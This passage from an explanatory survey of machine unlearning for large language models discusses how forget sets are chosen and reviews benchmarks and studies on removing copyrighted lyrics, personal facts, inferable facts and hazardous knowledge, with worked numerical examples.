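Even without a search tool, a model may be able to work out removed facts from what it still knows. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, argue that this is a basic limit on unlearning as a safety measure. If a developer removed a particular way of making a dangerous chemical, the model might still reconstruct it from ordinary chemistry, or it could arrive at a different method that nobody thought to remove. They consider privacy a more promising use, because the data to remove is specific and identifiable.

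The problem has the same form as the one with Carla's grandmother, but a dangerous ability depends on far more facts, many different combinations of them can support it, and almost every fact is useful to somebody. Removing all ordinary chemistry would block the combinations that include it, but *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* says that removing all high-school chemistry would probably be too broad. A model without that knowledge can't help a student, a nurse or a firefighter dealing with a spill.

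This problem is more serious for models that reason better. Most of the experiments above use models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, which would probably struggle to derive a workable method from textbook chemistry. A much stronger model might be able to do so, so a forget set that is adequate for one model may be too narrow for its successor, even if the list of dangerous facts stays the same.

The usual reply is that an incomplete proxy can still be useful. An attacker has to get through every stage of a project, so a model that lacks knowledge of one essential component may be of little help to a novice, even if it covers everything else. An expert could fill the gap, but would have needed the model less anyway. This suggests targeting components that attackers need and hardly anyone else does. Li and colleagues followed roughly this rule when they favoured offensive knowledge. They think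 the rule suits biology better than cybersecurity, where defenders need most of what attackers know. Developers could remove the history of biological weapons programmes from a model, for example, with little harm to medicine. For knowledge that both attackers and defenders need, Li and colleagues suggest giving the public the unlearned model and letting approved researchers use the original.

Some evidence suggests that forgetting the proxy extends to more dangerous material. Li and colleagues withheld 122 biology questions that they considered too sensitive to publish, and used them as a private test. Before unlearning, both of their models scored about the same on the private questions as on the public ones, and scores on the two sets then fell together. This is encouraging because the forget set was not supposed to contain the most hazardous knowledge. But the private questions came from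 the same project and had the same multiple-choice format, so they test whether forgetting extends to more sensitive facts, not whether the model could still guide someone through an attack that the experts hadn't imagined.

A low score also means less once the benchmark has shaped the training. Li and colleagues reason that a model with a low WMDP score probably lacks the knowledge needed to help an attacker. That is plausible for a model developed without reference to WMDP, but less plausible for one that has just gone through unlearning on the papers the experts used to write the questions. The procedure may have removed what those papers cover and left equally dangerous knowledge from other sources. A high score can also overstate what a model knows, since O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of the biology questions right.

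## Whether a dataset can stand in for the request

The WMDP team described a threat before collecting any documents. Most unlearning experiments skip that step because a benchmark supplies the forget set. According to *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025), most requests in the literature name specific text sequences, and researchers usually turn a request about a person or thing into a set of related samples.

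Critics think that starting from a given dataset ignores the problem of choosing the examples, and that a bad choice may do as much harm as a bad algorithm. A songwriter who wants a model to stop reciting her lyrics doesn't have a list of training documents, and a person who wants facts about herself removed can't see what the model has learned about her. Defenders of using a given dataset reply that researchers can compare algorithms fairly only by giving them all the same examples.

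A list of examples may not be enough even under the retraining definition, where the forget set and the target are the same. *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (Radić, Singhal and Sanyal, 2026) studies procedures that receive only the trained model and the examples to forget. It shows that their success depends on the learning method, because different datasets can produce the same model but require different results once the same examples are removed. For example, a model that stores only the largest number in its training data stores 9 whether the data is 2, 5 and 9 or 7 and 9. Removing the 9 should leave 5 in the first case and 7 in the second, but the procedure receives the same stored number and the same request in both.

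Similarly, an engineer who has only the model and the blog post can't tell whether the model also learned about Ana from the newspaper, or therefore whether it should still name her after the deletion. Radić and colleagues conclude that models designed for this kind of deletion may need to retain more information than ordinarily trained models do, which is a problem if the purpose is privacy.

### The footprint of a song

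*What to Forget in Unlearning?*, by Animesh Jha, Arpandeep Khatua and colleagues, tests how much the choice of examples matters when the request is to stop a model from reproducing a song or book word for word. Such a request covers only verbatim output, so the model should still be able to say where the Dursleys make Harry Potter sleep without reciting the page.

Jha and colleagues found that the words of a well-known work turn up in many places besides the official text, which is the obvious choice of forget set. In one training dataset, matches of at least five words cover 94.2% of the lyrics of "Never Gonna Give You Up", spread over at least 147 documents. Elsewhere they found the lyrics in a Python file, a newspaper report on a flash mob and a food review that uses the chorus to describe a sandwich. Copies also spread fast. Morgan Wallen released "Smile" on the last day of 2024, and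 matches of 50 words or more already covered the whole song in a web snapshot from January 2025.

About 20% of "Red Terror", by The Weeknd, matches a dataset that predates the song, because the song quotes a poem from 1910. An engineer who put every match in the forget set would also target the poem for removal. Another Weeknd song, "Drive", is newer than two of the models that Jha and colleagues examined, yet both give parts of it a high probability. The chorus repeats, so a model can predict a line from the one before it. The models did not learn those lines from a training document, so a search of the training data could not find their source.

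### From a request to a forget set

Jha and colleagues built a benchmark, CleanSlate, from 50 books and 4,616 songs from the Billboard Hot 100 charts. They give a model 100 characters of a work and calculate the probability that it continues with exactly the next 100. They count a passage as extractable if this probability is at least 0.001, meaning the real text would appear on average at least once in a thousand sampled continuations.

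The researchers tested six models with between 7 and 32 billion parameters. Each request covered 50 works that the model could partly recite, except for the smallest Olmo model, which could recite only 38 well enough to qualify. They then built a forget set in one of four ways. Two used BM25, a standard search formula that ranks texts by the words they share with a query and gives rare words more weight. One of these searched part of a pretraining dataset, and the other searched data from a later training stage. The third method looked for exact matches in the later data, and the fourth used the target passages themselves.

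The unlearning algorithm was always SimNPO, a simplified version of NPO that doesn't compare an answer's probability with its original value. The table shows the average net decrease in the number of extractable passages.

| Source of the forget set | Requested works | Other works |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 search, pretraining data | 21.4% | 23.4% |
| BM25 search, later data | 20.5% | 26.1% |
| Exact-match search, later data | 21.6% | 26.2% |
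| The target passages | 99.4% | 86.3% |

The searches did slightly more damage to works outside the request than to the requested ones. The difference is larger in passage counts than in percentages because there are so many other works. With the first search, Llama-3.1-8B lost 28.9% of its 599 extractable passages from requested works (about 170) and 51.2% of its 11,130 from the rest (about 5,700).

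Using the target passages almost eliminated recitation of the requested works, but also of most others. It sometimes removed knowledge that the request was meant to spare. Qwen3-8B's accuracy on questions about the content of the songs and books fell by 21.9 percentage points from 34.7%. Llama's score on a set of reasoning problems fell by 37.6 points, but the smaller Olmo model lost less than a point on average across six tests of general ability.

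A songwriter has her own lyrics, so she could easily supply the target passages. But Jha and colleagues treat this method as a check on the benchmark, not as a practical proposal, because it trains the model on the same passages that the test uses.

Several features of the experiment make it hard to attribute the damage to the forget sets alone. The retain set was always 1,646 extracts from Wikipedia, so nothing in the objective specifically protected the other songs. Including lyrics in the retain set might have reduced the damage. A drop from 0.0011 to 0.0009 also counts the same under the 0.001 cut-off as a drop from 0.9 to zero. Jha and colleagues chose the requested works because the models recited them readily, so passages from other works may have started closer to the cut-off.

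The searches also covered datasets for the Olmo 3 models, while the other four models had their own training data. This can't fully explain the weak results, because the first search cut extractable passages from requested works by only 1.0% for the smaller Olmo model, compared with 43.1% for the larger one.

The forget sets also differed in size. For Llama, the first search produced 2,901 examples and the target passages came to 8,513. For the larger Olmo model, the figures were 2,737 and 67,323. Each run made one pass through its forget set, so a larger set meant more updates to the parameters. Jha and colleagues treat size as part of what a data selection method provides, which is reasonable for a developer who only wants to know what works. But the comparison therefore can't separate the effect of better examples from the effect of more examples. Size alone doesn't explain the results,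 though, because for Llama the second search found more than twice as many examples as the first but suppressed fewer of the requested passages.

### The same examples with another algorithm

These results suggest that searching the training data finds the wrong text. Jha and colleagues then ran two other algorithms, RMU and UNDIAL, on the same forget sets. UNDIAL takes the scores from a frozen copy of the original model, lowers the score of each recorded token, and trains the model to match the resulting probabilities. The table gives averages for three of the six models, listing the fall for requested works first and the fall for other works second.

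| Source of the forget set | SimNPO | UNDIAL | RMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 search, pretraining data | 10.5% / 18.7% | 98.2% / 83.5% | 32.8% / 35.5% |
| The target passages | 100% / 84.9% | 100% / 84.1% | 67.5% / 66.1% |

With UNDIAL, the documents from the search worked almost as well as the target passages, so the search had found usable text, and the poor result with SimNPO came from pairing those documents with that method. RMU's results differed even more between models, which can't be seen from its averages. With the same kind of forget set, RMU cut extractable passages from requested works by 97.0% for Llama but increased them very slightly for the smaller Olmo model.

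This supports the critics less than it may seem. If two quite different forget sets produce nearly the same model, the choice between them can't have made much difference with that algorithm. The model may have lost a general tendency to continue familiar text word for word, which would explain why it lost thousands of other works along with the requested ones. Training strength could also matter, because SimNPO made one pass through the forget set with a low weight on forgetting, while UNDIAL made two with a weight eight times as high. Weights on different losses aren't directly comparable, but a stronger run of SimNPO might have narrowed the gap.

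No combination removed the requested works while leaving the others mostly intact. But UNDIAL preserved general ability when it used the target passages, with an average change of +0.1 points, compared with −5.1 for SimNPO, so the effect on general ability depended largely on the algorithm.

### Requests that don't match what the model knows

A privacy request is harder to turn into examples than a request to remove a song, whose text is available to the person making the request. Someone making a privacy request can list facts about herself but can't see which ones the model learned. Her list can therefore leave out facts the model learned and include facts it didn't, a problem that Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) call "forget-set misalignment" in *Confess What You Know*. (They are a different team from the Kim and colleagues whose system gives false answers in place of forbidden facts.)

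To study both mistakes, the researchers used 20 of TOFU's invented authors and divided 15 questions about each into three equal groups. The model learned the first two groups, but the request included only the first. The request also included the third group, which the model had never seen. The model also learned about the other 180 authors, whom no request mentioned. The researchers then ran gradient ascent for 60 steps, without a retain term, and measured the average probability of the correct answers.

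| Facts | Before | Request omits some known facts | Request also adds unknown facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known and requested | 0.995 | 0.312 | 0.292 |
| Known, about the same authors, not requested | 0.996 | 0.624 | 0.382 |
| About the other 180 authors | 0.995 | 0.658 | 0.412 |

In the first run, the omitted facts lost only slightly more probability than facts about unrelated authors, so most of that loss was general damage. Making the model forget some facts about a person did little to remove the rest. If Carla asks a developer to remove her grandmother's name and doesn't think to mention her school, the model will probably still name the school.

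Adding facts that the model never knew made the damage much worse. The requested answers ended at about the same probability in both runs, but the answers about unrelated authors fell to 0.412 with the added facts, compared with 0.658 without them. A cautious person who lists everything a model *might* know about her could therefore get a worse result than someone who lists less. This kind of change violates AGM's vacuity postulate.

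A retain term would probably have limited this damage, so the figures are more representative of plain gradient ascent than of current practice. But the two runs share the same starting model, algorithm and number of steps, so comparing them isolates the effect of the request well.

### Estimating the spread from gradients

Kim and colleagues explain these results with a short calculation. The gradient of a loss is a list of numbers, one for each parameter, that gives the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter increases. Let g_F be the gradient of the average loss on the forget set F. One step of gradient ascent moves the parameters θ in the direction that raises this loss:

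θ′ = θ + η · g_F

Here η is the learning rate, a small positive number that sets the size of the step. Now take any other set of questions D, whose loss has gradient g_D. For a small change in the parameters, the change in a smooth function is approximately its gradient multiplied by that change, entry by entry, and added up. Mathematicians call this sum an inner product and write it ⟨ , ⟩. So

L_D(θ′) ≈ L_D(θ) + ⟨θ′ − θ, g_D⟩

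and since θ′ − θ equals η · g_F,

change in loss on D ≈ η · ⟨g_F, g_D⟩

Suppose a model has only two parameters, the forget set's gradient is (3, 1) and η is 0.01. If the gradient for questions about Carla's school is (1, −3), the inner product is 3 − 3 = 0, and the step leaves the loss on those questions roughly unchanged. If the gradient for questions about other families is (2, 1), the inner product is 7, and the loss on them rises by about 0.07. If the product were negative, the loss would fall. For the forget set itself, the product is 3² + 1² = 10. Because this product is a sum of squares, it is positive unless the gradient is zero, so a small enough step raises the forget set's loss.

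The estimate predicts which material forgetting will reach. Facts about the same person are at special risk only if their gradient points in a similar direction to that of the requested facts. To separate this from general damage, Kim and colleagues subtract the effect on unrelated authors:

extra effect on omitted facts ≈ η · (⟨g_requested, g_omitted⟩ − ⟨g_requested, g_unrelated⟩)

This quantity stayed close to zero throughout the run, while the corresponding figure for the requested facts rose sharply. Judging by the gradients alone, the shared name created almost no special connection between the omitted facts and the requested ones.

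For a request that mixes known and unknown facts in equal numbers, the forget set's gradient is the average of the two groups' gradients. The damage to unrelated authors then splits into two parts:

change in loss on unrelated facts ≈ ½η · ⟨g_known, g_unrelated⟩ + ½η · ⟨g_unknown, g_unrelated⟩

The second part was much larger. Kim and colleagues argue that this is because the update for an unknown fact has no stored fact to act on, so it mostly alters parameters that the model uses for other answers. The size of the update probably contributes too. A model that already gives an answer with a probability of 0.995 has almost no loss on it, so the gradient starts out very small, whereas an answer it has never seen has a high loss and usually a large gradient.

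The calculation applies to one small step. The gradients change over a whole run, so the researchers recalculated them at every step and also measured the actual probabilities. They claim only that the estimate predicts the direction and relative size of the effects. The estimate is also hard to use as a warning, because an engineer needs examples of D to calculate g_D. An engineer who had examples of the facts missing from Carla's request could just add them to the forget set.

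### Asking the model what it knows

Kim and colleagues therefore propose getting the missing examples from the model. Their system, CONFS, starts with a name and asks the model five times to recall everything it can about that person. GPT-4o breaks the replies into single facts, each with a subject, a relation and a value, such as "Ana, place of birth, Porto". The system then asks follow-up questions about some of the values, such as when a book the model named came out.

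GPT-4o turns the resulting facts into questions and answers. Finally, the system asks the model each question five more times and drops any answer that the new replies mostly contradict, because inconsistent answers are probably fabricated. Building a forget set took about four minutes per person on one processor.

A stable answer stays on the list even if it is false, since the model would still give it to a user. The list can therefore specify which outputs to remove, but not which training data to remove, because a stable answer doesn't show which document the model learned it from.

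The researchers compared the results with the 400 question-and-answer pairs that TOFU uses to teach a model about 20 authors. CONFS produced 300 pairs, which covered 37.8% of the original facts, and 43.0% of the pairs matched an original fact. Two other methods that don't use the training data did worse. One of them, which had the model write free-form text in the style of the RWKU benchmark, produced 4,000 pairs but covered only 15.8% of the facts.

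By this count CONFS still misses more than 60% of what the model learned, which would worry anyone relying on it for privacy. Kim and colleagues reply that the count is too strict. An original answer may combine two facts, such as an author's full name and birthplace, and it counts as missed if CONFS splits them between two questions. More than half of the missed answers had at least one of their facts in the CONFS set. This is a fair point, but some of the partial matches are loose. In one of their examples, the original answer says an author was born in Dhaka, and the CONFS question asks in which city he "is located".

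Gradient ascent on the CONFS set lowered the probability of the original answers from 0.990 to 0.372, and that of answers about other authors from 0.989 to 0.621. The RWKU-style set produced about as much forgetting (0.385) but lowered the answers about other authors to 0.368, so the closer match between request and knowledge in CONFS seems to have spared a good deal of unrelated material. TOFU's own questions removed more of the target than CONFS did (0.303) but also did more damage to answers about other authors (0.331). On the first ten real people in RWKU, replacing the benchmark's forget set with the CONFS set made little difference with gradient ascent or NPO.

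CONFS finds only the facts that its prompts elicit from the model. Any it misses stay in the model, where an attacker with better prompts could extract them. The procedure also compiles a dossier on someone who wants less known about her, and its standard version sends that dossier to another company's model, GPT-4o. Developers could avoid sending it out by using open models that they run privately, which did GPT-4o's part of the work almost as well.

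CONFS also changes the request. It collects all the model's knowledge about a person, although Carla may want to remove one family connection and keep her published research. *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* (2026) formalizes the same choice. It defines a request as a set of entities, such as people, and the forget set as all the model's knowledge about them. The model should keep its knowledge about every other entity. But "Ana is Carla's grandmother" is knowledge about both women, so if Carla is in the set of entities and Ana isn't, the definition requires the model to both forget the fact and keep it.

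### When several facts share a passage

In TOFU, the model learns each fact from a separate question and answer. Most real text combines facts. A biography, for example, might give a woman's birthplace, job and children in a single paragraph. Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, tested whether this difference affects what unlearning can remove.

Researchers fine-tuned models on the same 862 facts about 100 invented people, but arranged the text in different ways. They then tried to remove particular facts using gradient ascent and a second method, which trains a copy of the model until it knows the forget set extremely well, measures how its parameters changed, and subtracts a multiple of that change from the original model.

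Wu and colleagues increased each method's strength step by step and plotted how much the model retained of the kept facts against how much it retained of the target. Their score is the area under this curve. A score of 0.5 means that the model loses both kinds of fact at the same rate, and a higher score means that it loses the target faster. The table gives the range of scores across the two methods, each with one or three wordings of every fact in the forget set.

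| Training text and target | Llama2-7B | Gemma2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| One fact per text, forget single facts | 0.62–0.72 | 0.63–0.67 |
| Several facts per passage in separate sentences, forget single facts | 0.60–0.69 | 0.57–0.61 |
| Several facts woven together, forget everything about a person | 0.55–0.59 | 0.55–0.56 |
| Several facts woven together, forget single facts | 0.49–0.56 | 0.45–0.52 |

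When a passage wove several facts together, trying to remove one removed the others about as fast. Putting each fact in its own sentence restored much of the difference in how fast the targeted fact and the others were removed. Wu and colleagues suspect that facts which share a passage become tied together as the model learns them, so that the same updates affect them all. They tested this only on fine-tuned models, because nobody outside the companies that train most pretrained models can see how a fact appeared in the training data. The effect was also less consistent on TOFU's fictional authors, where gradient ascent still scored 0.58 on woven passages, while the subtraction method scored about 0.5.

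These results qualify Kim and colleagues' finding that forgetting did not spread from one fact about an author to another. It may not have spread because TOFU teaches the facts separately. If a model learned about Carla from a family profile that mentioned both her grandmother and her school, removing the fact about her grandmother might well damage the one about her school too. The gradient estimate allows for this because it depends on how much the two facts' gradients overlap, not on whether the facts concern the same person.

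Facts the model had learned in three wordings were harder to remove than facts it had learned in one. But training the model on reworded versions of the facts to be kept made unlearning easier, and rewording all the facts made it slightly easier in most tests. The same forget set can therefore work well on one model and badly on another that knows the same facts, depending on training text the engineer may never see.

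Wu and colleagues suggest that developers could plan for this by keeping sensitive facts apart from the rest of the training text. Nobody can do so reliably, because people differ in what they consider sensitive. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that some celebrities would want their family details removed and others wouldn't mind. Private people are even harder to predict. A developer could separate obvious categories such as addresses and health records, but couldn't identify in advance every harmless-looking detail, such as a grandmother's name, that somebody might object to.

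### The case for a fixed forget set

Fixed forget sets are still useful for comparing algorithms. If one team tests its algorithm on well-chosen examples and another uses poor ones, nobody can tell whether the better result came from the algorithm or the data. Xu and colleagues therefore argue in their survey that comparing methods requires a shared account of what should be removed. The critics also change one thing at a time. CleanSlate holds the algorithm fixed to compare forget sets, and Wu and colleagues hold the facts fixed to compare training texts. Jha and colleagues accept that comparisons with a fixed forget set are valid, but add that the conclusions depend on how the set was chosen.

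For some requests, a list of examples fully specifies what to remove. If a hospital withdraws permission to use a particular file of records, the developer can put exactly those records in the forget set, and under the data view, nothing more is needed.

For other requests, the qualification matters in practice because changing the forget set can change which algorithm looks best. When CleanSlate supplied the target passages, SimNPO and UNDIAL tied for first place at suppressing the requested works, and RMU came last. With documents from the first BM25 search, UNDIAL still ranked first, but SimNPO came last, well behind RMU. A developer who had read only the first comparison might reasonably choose SimNPO, run it on search results for a songwriter's lyrics, and find that the model still recites most of the lyrics.

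## How far forgetting should reach into related facts

A fact, unlike a song's lyrics, can often be deduced from other facts. Even a forget set that covers every wording of a request for a fact may therefore leave the model able to deduce it. Suppose a model no longer says that Ana is Carla's grandmother but still names Ana as Ben's mother and Ben as Carla's father. Some researchers say the model hasn't forgotten the first fact until it loses at least one of the other two. Their critics count losing either as damage, because both are true, someone may need them, and nobody asked for their removal.

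The retraining definition often supports the critics of wider removal. If the documents about Ben stay in the training data, the reference model learns both facts and can combine them. Advocates of wider removal reply that Carla gains little if anyone can recover her grandmother's name by asking two questions.

### Deep unlearning

Ruihan Wu, Chhavi Yadav and colleagues were the first to state the wider goal formally, in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*. In their example, the target fact is that Wyatt Ross is Camila Flores's child. The model also contains the facts that Camila's husband is Xavier Ross and that Wyatt's father is Xavier. A rule links these two facts to the target: if X's husband is Z and Y's father is Z, then Y is X's child.

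Let K be the facts a model knows and R a list of such rules. The deductive closure, Ω(K, R), contains K and everything that follows from it by applying the rules as often as necessary. If unlearning removes a set of facts U, the model has deeply unlearned the target k when

k ∉ Ω(K \ U, R)

where K \ U is what remains. This is AGM's success postulate, with a fixed list of rules in place of the whole of logic.

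Deleting everything would satisfy the condition, so the researchers also define a minimal removal set, which no longer satisfies the condition if any fact in it is put back. In Camila's case, the target forms one such set with the fact about her husband and another with the fact about Wyatt's father. For more than half of the family facts in their dataset, a randomised search found between 6 and 17 minimal sets, and removing a single fact can require removing more than ten others.

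They score a method on two measures:

recall = the largest value of |U ∩ U\*| / |U\*| over all minimal sets U\*

accuracy = the share of facts outside the best-matching U\* that the model still knows

The dataset contains 400 family relationships and 300 biographical facts about 100 invented people. The researchers fine-tuned four models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters on it, then tried to remove 55 family facts one at a time using gradient ascent, NPO, the subtraction method and Who's Harry Potter. No method reached 80% on both recall and the share of other facts kept with any model. Gradient ascent on Llama2-7B came closest, keeping 77% of the other facts on average once recall had reached 80%. Yet gradient ascent could remove the target fact alone with little loss of other facts.

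The threshold of 0.8 is lenient. Blocking every derivation requires removing a whole minimal set, which gives a recall of 1, so someone can still derive the target at any lower recall. However, the algorithms received only the target, not the supporting facts. Their failure shows that forgetting doesn't spread from a target to its supporting facts by itself, but it doesn't show whether an engineer who knew those facts could remove them cleanly.

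When gradient ascent reached a recall of 0.8 on the two larger models, accuracy stayed above 80% for birthplaces, birth years and jobs but fell to about 60% for family relationships. The researchers suggest that this is because family facts are closer to the targets. Wording may also matter, because every family question follows the pattern "Who is Richard Perry to Reid Perry?", and training against one answer could disturb the others, whether or not those facts support the one being removed.

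### Cutting every path

An engineer who wants to remove supporting facts first has to choose which ones. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, treat this as a problem of cutting paths. A supporting path is a set of facts from which someone can work out the target, much like a kernel in the logic of belief bases. If C is the set of supporting facts to remove, it must share at least one fact with every path:

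C ∩ P ≠ ∅ for every supporting path P

Suppose there are two paths to the fact that Ana is Carla's grandmother, {a, b} and {a, c}:

- a: Ben is Carla's father.
- b: Ana is Ben's mother.
- c: Ana is the mother of Ben's full brother.

Removing a alone breaks both paths, so the smallest cut is {a}. An engineer who keeps a has to remove both b and c. But a may be the fact most worth keeping. A school might need to know who Carla's father is, while hardly anyone asks who Ben's mother or his brother's mother is. If losing a has a weight of 5 and losing b or c has a weight of 1 each, then removing a has a total weight of 5 and removing the other two has a total of only 2. Logic determines which cuts are acceptable, but the choice between them depends on the weights, much as belief contraction depends on entrenchment.

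Wang and colleagues use the model's confidence in a fact as the penalty for removing it. Confidence is easy to measure but a poor guide to what people need, since a model can be very sure of something trivial. This penalty also tends to favour removing the fewest facts. If all the confidences lie between 0.5 and 1, removing two facts can never carry a lower total penalty than removing one, so the procedure would remove fact a in the example however useful it was.

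Finding the chains of facts that support the target fact is harder than choosing which facts to remove to break them. DUMIC prompts the model for facts about the target's subject, then about each person or thing named in the replies, until a chain reaches the target's object or a length limit. Because replies omit much of the information stored in a model, DUMIC also decodes names from the model's intermediate activations. It then uses another language model to reject chains that connect the subject and object without supporting the target fact.

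The researchers tested DUMIC on Harry Potter, using Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma4-31B. For each model they chose the 100 facts with the most supporting paths and compared three forget sets. One contained only the targets, another added the cut, and the largest added every supporting fact the search found. For Qwen, these sets had 100, 236 and 616 examples.

Each cell in the table gives the path score, followed by the share of nearby answers that stayed the same. A path scores 1 if the model now gets any fact on it wrong or answers "Unknown". Otherwise, the score is the relative fall in the model's confidence in the path's weakest fact.

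| Model and method | Targets only | Targets and cut | Targets and all support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, gradient ascent | 0.799 / 0.885 | 0.926 / 0.745 | 0.963 / 0.707 |
| Qwen, NPO with retain term | 0.555 / 0.948 | 0.883 / 0.891 | 0.947 / 0.613 |
| Gemma, gradient ascent | 0.552 / 0.888 | 0.690 / 0.905 | 1.000 / 0.000 |
| Gemma, NPO with retain term | 0.387 / 0.926 | 0.583 / 0.844 | 0.999 / 0.196 |

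Using gradient ascent to remove all the supporting facts from Gemma changed every nearby answer and reduced the model's score on a set of reasoning tasks to zero. Removing only the cut, a selection of those facts, avoided this collapse and still broke more paths than removing the targets alone. This is a fairly strong case for removing only some supporting facts.

The evidence that a cut makes the target unrecoverable is weaker. The path score is an average over paths, but a target is unrecoverable only if every path to it is broken. If unlearning breaks nineteen of a target's twenty paths and leaves the last untouched, the target scores 0.95, although that one path is enough to recover it. The search also misses paths. On Gemma it found 828 usable paths without the decoded names and 1,376 with them. A search of a graph built from the novels found 2,794. When the researchers raised the number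 of targets on Qwen from 50 to 200, the average path score fell from 0.99 to 0.73.

Some of the improvement also came from using more examples. When Wang and colleagues enlarged Qwen's targets-only set to 236 examples, gradient ascent scored 0.871, so more than half of its gain did not depend on supporting facts. Choosing supporting facts still helped all five methods, by between 0.033 and 0.167, but it also changed more nearby answers with each method.

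The measure of damage is biased towards wider removal because it leaves out every fact in the target's supporting paths. If the procedure removes the fact that Ben is Carla's father, that loss doesn't count as damage, although a critic of wider removal would count it first.

### Forgetting without a list

Searching for paths takes time and will always miss some, so it would be useful to make a model forget related facts without a list. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried this in *UIPE* by making the unlearning update larger.

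They began with 12 invented people and ten private attributes for each. Every attribute had a target question, such as what illness John has, and a related one, such as what treatment he receives. A model that knows John needs regular insulin can infer that he has diabetes. The researchers trained Llama-2-7B in three ways and used gradient ascent for the unlearning:

| What the model learned | What it then had to forget |
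|---|---|
| Targets and related facts | Targets |
| Targets | Targets |
| Targets and related facts | Targets and related facts |

The model that had learned the related facts but had to forget only the targets kept more of the target answers than either of the other models. The researchers conclude that it reconstructed those answers from the related facts. That may be so, but they asked the target questions directly and measured word overlap with the original answers, which doesn't show whether the model inferred its answers. Learning two facts about John's illness may have made the first harder to remove. The model that had to forget both the targets and the related facts also trained on twice as many forgetting examples.

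Gradient ascent on the targets weakened the related answers too, up to a point. UIPE extends this effect by continuing in the same direction. If v is the change in the parameters that unlearning has already made, then

θ_new = θ_original + (1 + α) · v

where α is a positive number that the engineer chooses. The method relies on the idea that related facts have similar gradients. Suppose v has length 2, and the cosine of the angle between v and a related fact's gradient is 0.6. The update then moves the model 1.2 units in the direction that affects this fact. With α = 0.5, the movement grows to 1.8. For an unrelated fact with a cosine of 0.1, it grows from 0.2 to 0.3. Both increase by half, so the larger update reaches related facts more strongly only to the extent that the original one did. It can't recognise which facts support the target.

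On the 12 invented people, UIPE reduced both the target and the related answers further, with a small loss of general ability. On TOFU, UIPE brought one method close to a perfect score for matching the reference model when the task was to forget 1% of the data. At 10%, it didn't improve that method and improved three others only slightly. Raising α too far made gradient ascent perform worse, probably because the model forgot too much. TOFU tests how closely a model resembles a retrained one, not whether someone can infer the missing facts.

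Forgetting may not even extend to other questions about the same fact. Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026), in *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?*, tested this with claims from computer science papers, medical papers and retracted papers. One claim is that training a multilingual model on English job titles helps it rank skills in English but hurts it in other languages. The researchers turned each claim into multiple-choice, true-or-false and similar questions, and split these into two non-overlapping sets. They trained a model to forget set 1 and tested it on both. If the model had lost the claim, its score on set 2 should have fallen too.

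The table gives the percentage of answers that were exactly correct before and after unlearning. "Gradient difference" means gradient ascent combined with ordinary training on the retain set. MMLU measures general knowledge.

| Model, subject and method | Set 1 | Set 2 | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo, computer science, gradient difference | 94.2 → 58.2 | 89.2 → 88.2 | 58.8 → 56.4 |
| OLMo, medicine, gradient difference | 78.6 → 35.8 | 66.0 → 61.1 | 58.8 → 57.2 |
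| OLMo, retracted papers, gradient difference | 87.9 → 44.6 | 84.6 → 78.5 | 58.8 → 58.9 |
| Llama, medicine, NPO with retain term | 71.9 → 26.7 | 56.5 → 15.4 | 64.8 → 47.3 |
| Llama, retracted papers, NPO with retain term | 84.6 → 33.1 | 76.2 → 12.8 | 64.8 → 51.1 |

OLMo forgot the answers it was trained to forget and kept most of the others, which supports Paul and colleagues' view that current methods mainly suppress particular wordings. But in the two Llama runs, forgetting transferred to set 2, although general knowledge fell by 14 to 17 points. Set 2 scores were also probably below chance, so the model may have learned to avoid the right answers. And when OLMo was trained to forget set 2 of the computer science questions instead, its score fell by 16 points on set 1 and only 6 on set 2. Transfer therefore depends on which questions the model is trained to forget as well as on the claim.

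The benchmark's scoring matches the critics' position on supporting facts. One of its retain sets contains questions about claims in an earlier paper that the target paper cites, and a model scores lower if it has forgotten them. But scientists often cite earlier work because their own claims rest on it, so a test of deep unlearning might require the model to forget some of those claims.

### When the support is only probable

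Removal is usually less clear-cut than it is under the family rules. Even the rule about Camila can fail in a real family, where Wyatt might be Xavier's son from an earlier marriage. Outside invented datasets, most supporting facts change how likely the target fact is without proving it.

Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, replace the fixed rules with a judge. They define unlearning as successful if

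f(G, e) ≤ γ

where G is the set of facts the model still holds, together with its confidence in each, e is the target, f rates how firmly someone could infer e from G, and γ is the highest acceptable rating.

The researchers drew their target facts from YAGO3-10, a graph of over a million facts taken largely from Wikipedia and Wikidata. For each of two models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, they chose 200 facts that the model knew. After unlearning, they asked the model about facts that might link the target's subject and object in up to three steps, and kept those it affirmed with enough confidence. OpenAI's o4-mini then rated from 0 to 5 how strongly these facts supported the target. It was instructed to use only these facts, and it did so in the 50 cases the researchers checked by hand. Its ratings correlated strongly with those of three PhD students.

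In one case, a model became uncertain whether B+H Architects created Brookfield Place in Toronto. It still treated as true that the firm was known for Brookfield Office Properties and that this company owned Brookfield Place, so the judge could infer the target fact. The inference is reasonable but not certain, since an architect can work for a property company without designing every building it owns.

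Measured effectiveness is the average relative fall in the judge's rating. In most settings, it was at least 20% lower when the judge had the supporting facts than when it had only the target, and in more than half it was over 30% lower. Some of these drops are small in absolute terms because the method had barely worked to begin with. One score fell by 74%, but only from 0.027 to 0.007. NPO on Llama is a more informative case. It scored 0.690 on the target alone and 0.585 with the supporting facts, while leaving 94% of nearby answers unchanged.

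Wei and colleagues also found that unlearning looked more successful when they ignored facts in which the model had less confidence, so these low-confidence facts can still reveal a target fact. A strict rule can't represent this kind of inference. In their example, someone is trying to learn whether a certain person is a company's chief executive. The model's answers might include that she oversees operations, attends board meetings and signs executive decisions. Together these facts make it likely that she is the chief executive, though none of them proves it.

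In such cases, there may be no minimal set of facts to remove. Suppose a questioner starts with a 10% belief in the target, which is odds of 1 to 9, and two independent clues each multiply the odds by 4. With both clues, the odds are 16 to 9, or 64%. Removing either clue lowers the belief to 31%, and removing both returns it to 10%. Whether the engineer should remove one clue, both or neither depends on how much confidence Carla will tolerate in a stranger's guess. Removing clues one at a time can also miss their combined effect, because each may look harmless alone.

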